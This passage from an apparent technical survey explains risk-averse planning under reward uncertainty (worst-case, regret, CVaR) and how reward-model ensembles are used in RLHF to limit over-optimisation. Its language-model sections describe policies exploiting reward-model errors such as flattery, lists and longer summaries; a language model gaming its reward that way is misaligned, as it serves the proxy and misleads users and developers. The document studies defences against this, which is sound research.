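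The uncertainty in this posterior works much as it did for lava. Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tested whether the variance of the inferred reward could identify the affected responses. The variance identified them far better than a toxicity classifier, which was close to chance. Across responses, the variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with distance from the training data. Part of this correlation follows from the method, because the variance of a linear reward grows as the features move away from their training average.

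The posterior also narrowed over five rounds of data, which improved the results when Bou and colleagues trained the original model on the inferred reward. With the first round's posterior, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With later posteriors, it wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. They trained on the posterior mean in every round, so the variance that had flagged the unfamiliar inputs did not make the model cautious.

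## Planning for the worse rewards in the posterior

A robot that is 90% sure the papers on the desk are junk will shred them if it plans for the mean reward. It will box them only if it gives more than 10% weight to the reward function under which they matter. Planners can add this extra weight in several ways, which differ in how much caution they produce and how much reward they lose when the unfamiliar thing is harmless.

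### The worst reward in a sample

Alice's robot drove around the lava because it judged each route by the worst reward in a sample from its posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Let $w_1, \dots, w_N$ be the sampled weights. The whole-trajectory rule picks the trajectory with the highest total reward under whichever single sample is worst for it:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{i}\; w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

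The per-step rule finds the worst sample separately at each step and adds up the results:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \sum_{s_t \in \xi}\, \min_{i}\; w_i^{\top}\phi(s_t)$$

The per-step rule is more conservative than the whole-trajectory rule because a different sample can be the worst at each step. Suppose a route crosses one square of lava and one of ice. One sampled reward gives lava −10 and ice +10, and another gives the reverse. Both rewards give the route a total of 0, so the whole-trajectory rule scores it at 0. The per-step rule takes −10 for each square and scores the route at −20, although neither reward gives that total.

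Even so, the per-step rule held up much better when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two. They suspect sampling is the reason, since the per-step rule's extra pessimism can make up for having few samples from the posterior. Suppose a map has three unfamiliar terrains, and each independently has a one-in-three chance of a weight of −10. To count all three as bad on one route, the whole-trajectory rule needs a single sample that is bad for all three, and a set of 20 samples lacks one 47% of the time. The per-step rule needs only one bad sample for each terrain, and 20 samples fall short of that about 0.1% of the time.

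The per-step rule is also easier to compute, because taking the minimum at each state gives an ordinary reward function that any standard planner can use. The whole-trajectory rule needs a special method. But in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) rejected letting the reward be chosen step by step for their own criterion, because this gives too much power to the imaginary adversary who chooses it.

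Other methods reduce the posterior to one cautious reward before the robot plans. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018) describes a robot that computes the highest value it could achieve under each candidate reward, then plans for the candidate where that value is lowest. At the desk, the highest achievable value is 10 if the papers are junk and 4 if they matter, so this robot plans as if they matter and boxes them. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) describes a method that fixes one cautious set of terrain weights at the end of training. Planning then takes no more computation than with an ordinary reward, and the robot avoids terrain whose weight is uncertain.

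### Choosing a reference point

Adding the same constants to every option's features doesn't change a mean-reward planner's choice, because every option's mean reward changes by the same amount. But it can change a worst-case planner's choice, because the amount differs between candidate rewards.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. If the designer shifts the features so that the second action's are all zero, that action scores 0 under every reward. The first action's worst case is then negative unless it is at least as good as the second under every sampled reward, so the agent almost always picks the second. If the designer had instead set the first action's features to zero, the agent would have favoured the first. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so a worst-case planner has to measure each reward against a more meaningful baseline.

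They tried three reference points. One gives the initial state a value of zero under every reward, so an agent that is very unsure tends to stay where it is. Another uses the feature totals from training, $\tilde\phi$, so an unsure agent tries to reproduce what it would have done there. The last compares a trajectory with all the others available, by subtracting

$$c_i = \log \int \exp\left(w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi)\right)d\xi$$

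from its reward under each sample $w_i$. This constant is large when a reward makes high totals easy to reach, so a trajectory scores well only if it does well relative to the alternatives.

At the desk, the reference point can reverse the worst-case choice. The designer was thinking of old printouts, so in training the robot would have shredded everything:

| Reference point | Shred (junk / papers matter) | Box (junk / papers matter) | Worst-case choice |
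|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state: stack untouched | +10 / −40 | +4 / +4 | Box |
| Training behaviour: shredding | 0 / 0 | −6 / +44 | Shred |
| All available actions | 0 / −44 | −6 / 0 | Box |

The training reference did best in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a route like those it had taken in training. They expect the best reference to depend on the situation. Falling back on training behaviour is safe when that behaviour is still harmless in the new setting. In the desk example, that behaviour is shredding, which is what the robot should be unsure about.

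The comparison with all available actions resembles an older criterion based on regret. Regan and Boutilier choose the policy that minimizes the largest regret over all the rewards that remain possible. If that regret is $\delta$, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than $\delta$, whichever of those rewards is true. They argue that plain worst-case planning is too conservative because it penalizes a policy for doing badly under a reward even when no policy could do better.

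Boxing has a largest regret of 6 and shredding one of 44, so a robot that minimises its largest regret boxes the papers. If it may randomise, it does slightly better by shredding 12% of the time, which lowers its largest regret to 5.28. Using regret removes the need to choose a zero point, but the robot's choice still depends on the scale of the rewards. If we multiply the "junk" reward by ten, boxing has a regret of 60, and the robot prefers to shred.

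To find the policy, Regan and Boutilier start with a short list of rewards and compute the best policy against it. They then search for the reward under which that policy has the most regret, add it to the list and repeat until no other reward gives more regret than those already on the list. The search is slow because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies the same criterion to problems where the transitions and starting states may vary along with the reward.

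### Conditional value at risk

The worst case over the full posterior does not depend on how probable the worst reward is. A robot that plans for it never shreds the papers, even at $p = 0.999999$, as long as it thinks there is some chance they matter.

In practice the robot has only a sample of the possible rewards, so its caution depends on the sample's size. At $p = 0.99$, a sample of 50 rewards misses the bad one 61% of the time, and the robot then shreds. A sample of 500 misses it less than 1% of the time. Two robots with identical beliefs can therefore act differently if one draws more samples. *RCSP* (2026), which concerns robots moving among obstacles, raises the related objection that planning for the single worst sample lets one extreme or noisy sample determine the whole command. The robot then brakes, hesitates or takes long detours even when most plausible futures are safe.

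Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, avoids this by averaging over the worst fixed fraction of cases. Let $X$ be a policy's expected return under a reward drawn from the posterior, and let $\alpha$ be 0.95. The value at risk is the cut-off that separates the worst 5% of values of $X$ from the rest, and CVaR is the average of the values below it.

The value at risk alone is a poor guide because it doesn't measure how bad the worst 5% is. At $p = 0.96$ the cut-off for shredding is +10, so a robot that planned for the value at risk would shred, even if the possible loss were 40 million instead of 40.

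When the candidate rewards are few, the 5% boundary can fall in the middle of one of them, and the simple definition no longer works. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced a formula that later work extended to such cases. They were minimising losses on investment portfolios. For returns, the formula becomes

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}[X] = \max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\sigma - X)_+\right]\right)$$

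where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The number $\sigma$ is a trial cut-off, and the second term charges for the average amount by which returns fall below it. The best $\sigma$ is the value at risk, so the maximisation finds the cut-off and the average together.

At the desk with $p = 0.9$, only $\sigma = 10$ and $\sigma = -40$ need checking. The first gives $10 - 20 \times 0.1 \times 50 = -90$ and the second gives −40, so the CVaR of shredding is −40. The bad reward has a probability of 10% and fills the worst 5% completely. Boxing is still worth 4, so the robot boxes. At $p = 0.99$, $\sigma = 10$ gives $10 - 20 \times 0.01 \times 50 = 0$, which is still below 4. In general, when $p$ is above 0.95, the CVaR of shredding is

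$$10 - 1000\,(1-p)$$

which exceeds 4 only when $p$ is above 0.994. Changing the size of the tail moves the threshold:

| How the robot judges shredding | Shreds when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| Average over the whole posterior | 0.88 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.988 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.994 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0.9988 |
| True worst case | never |

These figures set the reward for an untouched stack to zero. CVaR depends on the reference point, just as the worst case does. If the robot instead measures rewards relative to shredding, boxing becomes the risky option, and planning for the worst 5% leads it to shred whenever $p$ is above 0.044.

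### Trading the average against the tail

Planning for CVaR alone can also produce odd behaviour, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning, the method of Brown and colleagues, maximises a mixture of the two goals:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[X] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}[X]$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives mean-reward planning, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives pure CVaR. At the desk with $p = 0.9$, shredding scores $5\lambda - 40(1-\lambda)$, so the robot shreds only if $\lambda$ is above 0.978.

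The mixture is practical because it reduces to a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Suppose the robot has sampled rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$ with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_N$. As in the proof about mean rewards, the return under each is a sum over the policy's discounted action counts, $V_i = \sum_{s,a} u(s,a)\, r_i(s,a)$. The program then chooses the counts $u$, the cut-off $\sigma$ and one shortfall $z_i$ per sampled reward to maximise

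$$\lambda\sum_i q_i V_i + (1-\lambda)\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i q_i z_i\right)$$

subject to $z_i \ge \sigma - V_i$ and $z_i \ge 0$, with further linear constraints ensuring that some policy could produce the counts. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

They first tested the method on a factory deciding when to replace parts in ageing machines. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of a very large cost, which grows as the machine ages. With 2,000 sampled rewards and a 1% tail, the mean-reward policy never replaced anything. The pure CVaR policy always replaced parts in the oldest of four states and sometimes did so in the middle two. Policies between these two gave up a little average return for a large improvement in the tail.

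In another test, the choice of reference point changed the agent's path. The agent saw one demonstration that kept to white squares in a grid, and it did not know how large the penalty for red squares was. When it planned for the mean reward, it took a short cut through red. The pure CVaR agent also went through one red square, because some sampled rewards penalized white squares heavily and red ones only slightly more, which made a long white route risky too. When Brown and colleagues measured each policy's return relative to the demonstrator's, the same method with the same posterior avoided red completely, because entering a kind of square the demonstrator had never entered now looked risky.

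The linear program needs a known transition rule and a finite list of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both restrictions by using a policy-gradient method, which improves a policy by running it and making the actions that turned out well more likely. The agent scores each batch of runs under every sampled reward, finds the cut-off $\sigma$, and gives extra weight to the rewards under which the current policy does worst. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, a reward in the tail counts 21 times as much as an equally probable reward outside it. The extra scoring takes more computation but no additional runs.

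In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal past grey regions that added 5 to its reward on average but had a 5% chance of subtracting 500. With a high $\lambda$ the robot went straight through them, and with a low $\lambda$ it took a longer path that avoided almost all of them. At $\lambda = 0$ training became unstable, and the resulting policy did worse than the $\lambda = 0.2$ policy both on average and in the tail.

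Javed and colleagues then inferred posteriors from people's preferences between demonstrations. The most informative comparison is with an agent that planned for the mean of a posterior inferred in the same way:

| Task | Measure | Mean-reward planning | Mixture of mean and CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting rubbish | Pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Collecting rubbish | Steps in the forbidden region | 1.2 | 0.1 |
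| Robot arm | Steps in the uncertain region | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Robot arm | Steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |

In the rubbish task, the robot avoided the forbidden region and also collected five times as much rubbish. The three preferences it had learned from did not settle whether staying in the white area was good in itself. The mean reward valued this about as highly as picking up rubbish, so the mean-reward agent had little reason to collect any. Many sampled rewards gave staying in the white area a negative weight, and only collecting rubbish did well under all of them. Risk aversion can therefore give an agent a reason to act, if doing nothing is bad under some plausible rewards. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Javed and colleagues reported results for the best value of $\lambda$ in the rubbish task. The results for the robot arm also varied widely between runs.

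### Uncertain rewards and random outcomes

CVaR can also guard against bad luck when the agent knows the reward. Suppose the robot is certain the papers are junk, but the shredder has a 10% chance of breaking, and a break would bring the total reward to −40. The average is again 5. A robot that is averse only to uncertainty about the reward shreds the papers, because it considers only one reward function possible and shredding has an expected return of 5 under it, while a robot that is averse to random outcomes boxes them.

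The choices reverse when the shredder is reliable and the papers may matter. Nothing about the outcome is random once the reward is fixed, so a robot that uses the mean reward and is averse only to bad luck values shredding at exactly 5 and shreds the papers, while the robot that is averse to reward uncertainty boxes them.

Aleatoric risk comes from random outcomes, and epistemic risk comes from the agent's ignorance. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses only epistemic risk. It averages out the random outcomes within each possible decision process, then takes CVaR over the processes. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies CVaR to the total return instead, which covers both kinds of risk. In the rubbish experiment, Javed and colleagues also tested a method that guards only against random outcomes under a single learned reward. It collected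 1.1 pieces of rubbish and spent more time in the forbidden region than the mean-reward agent.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a different kind of risk aversion, in which an AI values each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would take \$40 for certain over an even chance of \$100 or nothing. This makes it cautious about gambles, but it could still be completely sure of a mistaken reward function.

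### The cost of avoiding what is unfamiliar

Worst-case planning keeps Alice's robot out of the lava, but it also keeps the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. The robot's posterior for each contains both large positive and large negative reward weights, so the planner treats the lava and the gold alike.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures the downside of planning for the worse rewards in 100 small random grids, where the expert's demonstrations covered at most 25 of 64 squares. Returns are scaled so that, under the true reward, a random policy earns 0 and the best policy earns 100. That best policy averaged −4.1 over the worst 10% of the posterior because it does not avoid squares whose reward is uncertain. A planner that maximises this average, called CVaR, would choose a different policy.

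With an accurate posterior, planning for CVaR instead of the mean raised the score over the worst 10% from 59.9 to 62.1, a gain smaller than the standard error, and lowered the average from 112.1 to 107.7. With the approximate posterior that the method produces, the same change lowered the average much more, from 106.4 to 89.6, and raised the score over the worst 10% only from 49.0 to 49.7.

Liampas calls a severe version of this problem "blindness to success", in which the agent puts so much weight on certainty that it ignores its goal and stays in places it considers safe. In his grid world, two of the four risk-averse planners he compared stayed close to the starting square. The best of the four subtracted the variance of the reward from its mean. Another subtracted 100 times the variance, and the other two used the worst of 10 samples and the worst of 100.

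Subtracting variance has a flaw of its own, because it penalises good surprises as much as bad ones. Take an action that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6. Its mean is 3 and its variance is 9, so it scores −6, while a guaranteed loss of 5 scores −5. The robot would choose the loss, even though the other action is never worth less than 0. Liampas warns that a large enough penalty could lead an agent to do something harmful because it is sure of the reward. Choosing by CVaR never leads to this mistake, since an action that is better under every reward also has a better average over its worst cases.

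A more direct remedy is to ask someone about the unfamiliar thing, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect to be essential. Cohen (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describes an idealised agent that plans for the worst of a set of world models and can hand any decision to a mentor. A single parameter sets the size of the set. Given an assumption about the models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before, even if its designers could not have said which events they feared. Pessimism alone would discourage the agent from ever trying anything new, so it gains experience from the mentor's decisions. Over time the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero.

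## Penalising reward-model uncertainty in language models

Nobody can write a reward function that identifies a good answer to any question, so developers of language models learn one from people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process with the reward missing. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition adds that token to the text. Because the transitions are deterministic, the agent is uncertain only about the reward.

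The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses to a prompt $x$, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The training assumes that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\right)}$$

which is the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\beta = 1$. Developers then train the language model, which is the policy, to maximise

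$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before this stage, and the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's responses have moved from the old one's. The weight $\eta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

The reward model is most reliable on responses like those that people compared. Training pushes the policy away from these and towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. In what is called over-optimisation, quality usually rises with the score for a while, then falls as the score keeps rising. Leo Gao and colleagues found an inexpensive way to study this. They use a large "gold" reward model in place of people, both to label the comparisons that smaller reward models learn from and to evaluate the resulting policy.

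### Three ways to combine several reward models

A single reward model gives a score with no measure of confidence. An ensemble provides one. Developers train several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points, and treat their scores as a sample from a reward posterior. In Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the researchers compare three rules for combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of one response:

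$$\text{mean: } \bar R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \qquad \text{minimum: } \min_i R_i \qquad \text{variance penalty: } \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2$$

Suppose four of five models give response A a score of 2 and the fifth gives it −3, while all five give response B a score of 0.5.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Minimum | −3 | 0.5 | B |
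| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | −1 | 0.5 | B |

Optimising the ensemble's mean reward is mean-reward planning with the ensemble as the posterior. It adds no caution, but it averages out mistakes that only one model makes. Optimising the ensemble's minimum reward is worst-case planning applied to each response separately.

Taking the minimum across reward models also requires a shared reference point, because comparisons determine only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. A reward model that added 10 to all its scores for one prompt would fit the data equally well, but its score would almost never be the minimum on that prompt. To prevent this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each compared pair towards zero.

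### The 2023 experiments

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They optimised against the ensembles with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. The largest $n$ was 12,500.

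In best-of-$n$ sampling, all three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% in final gold score with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Using the mean still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty ($\eta = 0.01$) to them prevented it with no visible loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance.

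The five models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained network, so they may have shared errors that came from it. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. Fine-tuning each network five times gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out summary comparisons, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

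Pretraining the ensemble members separately improved results. With the largest models choosing among sampled summaries, an ensemble of separately pretrained models beat the starting policy on 90% of prompts, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and an average of 85.3% for single models. The rule for combining scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the other rules. These results were judged by a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. A second evaluation, by a language model that had not been trained on them, showed more over-optimisation.

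Even in the more varied ensembles, the models shared errors. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparison data were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half the answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source, while policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

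Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The Lavaland robot avoided the lava only because its candidate reward functions assigned lava different rewards. If they had all assigned it a high reward, a worst-case planner would have driven into it.

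### Why disagreement misses shared errors

The limit is mathematical, as Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove. Write each model's score as the true quality plus an error, where the errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between models. If the models are calibrated to a common scale, then

$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\rho\right), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{k-1}{k}(1-\rho)$$

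With five models and $\sigma^2 = 1$, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Error left in the mean | Disagreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

As the errors become more alike, the mean becomes less accurate and the warning signal gets weaker. Adding more models helps little. At a correlation of 0.5, the error in the mean never falls below 0.5, however large the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab estimated that one panel of four real reward models was worth only about 1.5 independent ones.

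Detecting an error that all the models share takes outside evidence about quality, because it can't be found from their scores alone. If all five models give 2 extra points for flattery, their scores are the same as if flattery really were worth 2 points. Afrin and Shihab propose two independent outside measures, but the resulting guarantee was too loose to be useful on a real task, where they had 80 pairs of answers and would have needed about 100,000.

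They also compared six ways of using five reward models to choose among 32 answers to a maths problem. Between 7.5% and 10.8% of the chosen answers were correct, depending on the method. Taking the plain mean gave 10.0%, and no other method was reliably better. The test could have detected only large differences, though, because the small model that wrote the answers got just 3% of them right.

### How large the penalty should be

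Coste and colleagues treated $\lambda$ as a number to tune. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it from the KL penalty instead. They imagine an adversary who can replace the reward posterior with a less favourable distribution, but who pays $\eta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The worst the adversary can do to a response is to lower its reward to

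$$\tilde r = -\eta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\eta}\right]$$

As $\eta$ grows, the adversary can change less and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. As $\eta$ shrinks to zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum. If the posterior is normal, $\tilde r$ is the mean minus the variance divided by $2\eta$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\eta)$. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that using the same $\eta$ for the adversary and the policy is a simplification.

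For response A, with scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, the formula gives −1.4 at $\eta = 1$, and the variance penalty gives −1. At $\eta = 0.1$, the formula gives −2.8 and the variance penalty gives −19, although no model scored the response below −3. The variance is also hard to estimate from only five models, with a typical error of about 71%.

In a second derivation, uncertainty raises a response's score. One standard treatment of reinforcement learning takes the probability that a response is optimal to be $e^{r/\eta}$, with rewards shifted so that none is above zero. Averaging that probability over the posterior gives an effective reward of $\eta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\eta}]$, which is never below the mean. At $\eta = 1$, response A scores 1.8, against a mean of 1, because averaging the exponential gives extra weight to the reward models that score the response highest.

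### Results since 2024

The variance penalty did poorly on summaries in Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The ensemble consisted of three smaller reward models, so that its total size was comparable to that of the single reward model. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a gold model preferred the policy's response to a human-written one.

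| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | Variance penalty | Ono and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
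| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

On summaries, the penalty was worse than no penalty at every size. On instructions, the penalty was better, but mainly because ordinary training had made the policy worse. With the penalty, the policy ended roughly where it started. Four of the six variance-penalty figures come from a single run.

Ono and colleagues' own method uses one reward model. For each response, it calculates how much the model's final layer would have to change to move the response's score across the average for its prompt. Training then gives less weight to responses that a small change would move across the average. This caution is selective, since the policy can still learn freely from responses that only a large change would move.

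Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, also use a single reward model. After ordinary training, they fine-tune it to lower the scores of the responses that best-of-$n$ sampling would pick, relative to the scores of a reference policy's responses, while still fitting the human comparisons. On the summary task, this raised the win rate of best-of-$n$ sampling against human summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. A policy trained by reinforcement learning against the pessimistic model, without a KL penalty, also did well, although its responses had moved far from the data. A cautious reward model therefore need not keep the policy close to the data.

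Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The implicit reward for a response depends on how much more likely the policy has become to give it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes an ensemble version that takes the minimum of the implicit rewards from several trained policies.

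Other work estimates reward uncertainty with less computation or uses it for something other than a penalty. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three output layers did about as well as three full models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes a method that keeps a posterior over only the last layer, about 512 parameters, and uses it to choose which comparisons to ask people to make. The new comparisons reduce the uncertainty, while a penalty only discourages the language model from producing responses whose reward is uncertain.

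*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies trained more conservatively on fixed data over-optimised more when they later trained against a reward ensemble. This seems to count against caution altogether, but the experiment varied the strength of DPO's pull towards the reference policy and did not test a penalty on disagreement. It also compared only three settings, which would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. The proposed cause, that conservative policies become less varied, has little support, because the three policies had nearly the same entropy before training against the ensemble.

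### Caution about unlucky responses

Some methods with similar names address a different risk: a language model gives varying responses to the same prompt, and a few may be toxic. The method in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) trains mainly on the worst-scoring cases, a form of CVaR, but takes every score from one existing reward model. It guards against random outcomes but not against errors in the reward, like the desk robot that accounts for a broken shredder but not for whether the papers matter. In one of the paper's examples, a review calls a television film horrendous and boring, and the policy continues it with praise for the casting. The sentiment model scores this well, as intended, but the method cannot check whether the sentiment model measures the right thing.

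In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model that takes a risk level as an input, so users can choose how risk-averse it is when they run it. The risk is still only the variation in reward across the model's own responses, as scored by one fixed reward model. If that reward model overrates flattery, a policy that always flatters looks safe at every setting.

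### What remains after training

An ensemble penalty lowers the reward for responses on which the reward models disagree, so the policy learns to produce them less often. Developers normally deploy the trained policy without the reward models, and the training procedure does not give the policy its own reward posterior.

Suppose a language model has to clear out a folder of files instead of a desk. If the reward models disagreed about deletions during training, the language model may have learned to delete less in folders like the ones it saw. The desk robot lowers its value of $p$ when it sees the owner box a similar stack. The language model has no such number to update, and whether it becomes more careful after seeing the owner back up a file depends on its training. A separate rule against irreversible tool calls could stop the deletion, but it would give the model no information about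 whether the files matter.

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a partial exception, because the reward models score every set of responses at the time of use. The deployed system therefore contains something like a reward posterior, but it can use this posterior only to choose among finished responses, and the reward models do not update on what the user does.

Rohin Shah considers assistance games a good framework but raises this gap as a reason not to rely on them. If developers build general AI by scaling up deep learning, training amounts to a search for a program that scores well, and the intelligence lies in the program that the search finds. To get the safety benefits of an assistance game, that program would itself have to be uncertain about what people want and reduce its uncertainty by watching them. Developers cannot design it to do so, because they only constrain its behaviour on the training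 inputs, and many programs would behave the same way there whether or not they reason like an assistant in the game. Shah would be more hopeful if general AI came from explicit planning or search, where developers could build in the uncertainty by hand.

The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues support Shah's premise that training underdetermines behaviour, since 25 networks with almost equal accuracy scored new responses differently. But this is evidence about scoring, not about how a policy reasons. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on each side. Their policy responded sensibly to untrained risk levels within the range covered in training, so training can instil a disposition that carries over at least to similar settings. But they controlled the policy more reliably by feeding the risk level directly into the model's parameters than by stating it in the prompt. AssistanceZero,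 the agent that plays an assistance game with an enormous number of possible goals, plans with an explicit search over predicted rewards, which is the case Shah exempts. The ensemble experiments measure the quality of what the policies write, so they do not show whether a policy is unsure what its user wants or has only learned to avoid certain kinds of text.

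## Keeping options open while expecting to learn

A robot that plans for the average reward shreds the papers on the desk once it is more than 88% sure they are junk. That threshold assumes the robot will never learn anything more about them. Suppose the robot boxes the papers today, and the owner comes back tomorrow and tells it whether they matter. If they are junk, the robot shreds them then, which adds 5 to the 4 it earned by boxing. If they matter, it leaves them in the box.

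Boxing is now worth $4 + 5p$, while shredding today is still worth $50p - 40$, so shredding today is better only when $p$ is above 0.978. The robot still maximizes its average reward, with no aversion to risk. Waiting lowers its reward by 1 if the papers are junk, from 10 to 9, but raises it by 44 if they matter, from −40 to 4.

When the robot expects to learn more, the spread of its beliefs affects its choice. When there was nothing more to learn, the ordinary robot at $p = 0.9$, the high-stakes robot with payoffs of 110 and −940, and the robot that was certain of its payoff all valued shredding at 5, and all shredded. Suppose now that waiting a day lowers each robot's payoff by 1. Boxing and waiting is worth 8.5 to the ordinary robot and 98.5 to the high-stakes robot, so both box. The certain robot gets 4 by waiting and 5 by shredding today, so it still shreds.

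The effect depends on how likely the owner is to answer. If she never answers, the robot has to decide tomorrow with the beliefs it has today, and shredding papers that matter would still leave it with −40.

| Chance that the owner answers tomorrow | Robot shreds today when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.889 |
| 50% | 0.957 |
| 100% | 0.978 |

### Irreversible decisions in economics

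Economists worked out this argument in 1974 for decisions about land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry in a separate paper, considered whether to develop a piece of land when nobody can undo the development and nobody yet knows how valuable the untouched land will turn out to be. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. There are two periods, and the uncertainty, written $\theta$, clears up at the start of the second. Let $B(0,\theta)$ be the second-period benefit if the land is still untouched and $B(1,\theta)$ the benefit if someone has developed it. A planner who preserves the land now and decides later can expect a second-period benefit of

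$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{B(0,\theta),\, B(1,\theta)\}\right]$$

A planner who preserves the land now but settles the second-period decision in advance can expect only

$$\max\left\{\mathbb{E}[B(0,\theta)],\; \mathbb{E}[B(1,\theta)]\right\}$$

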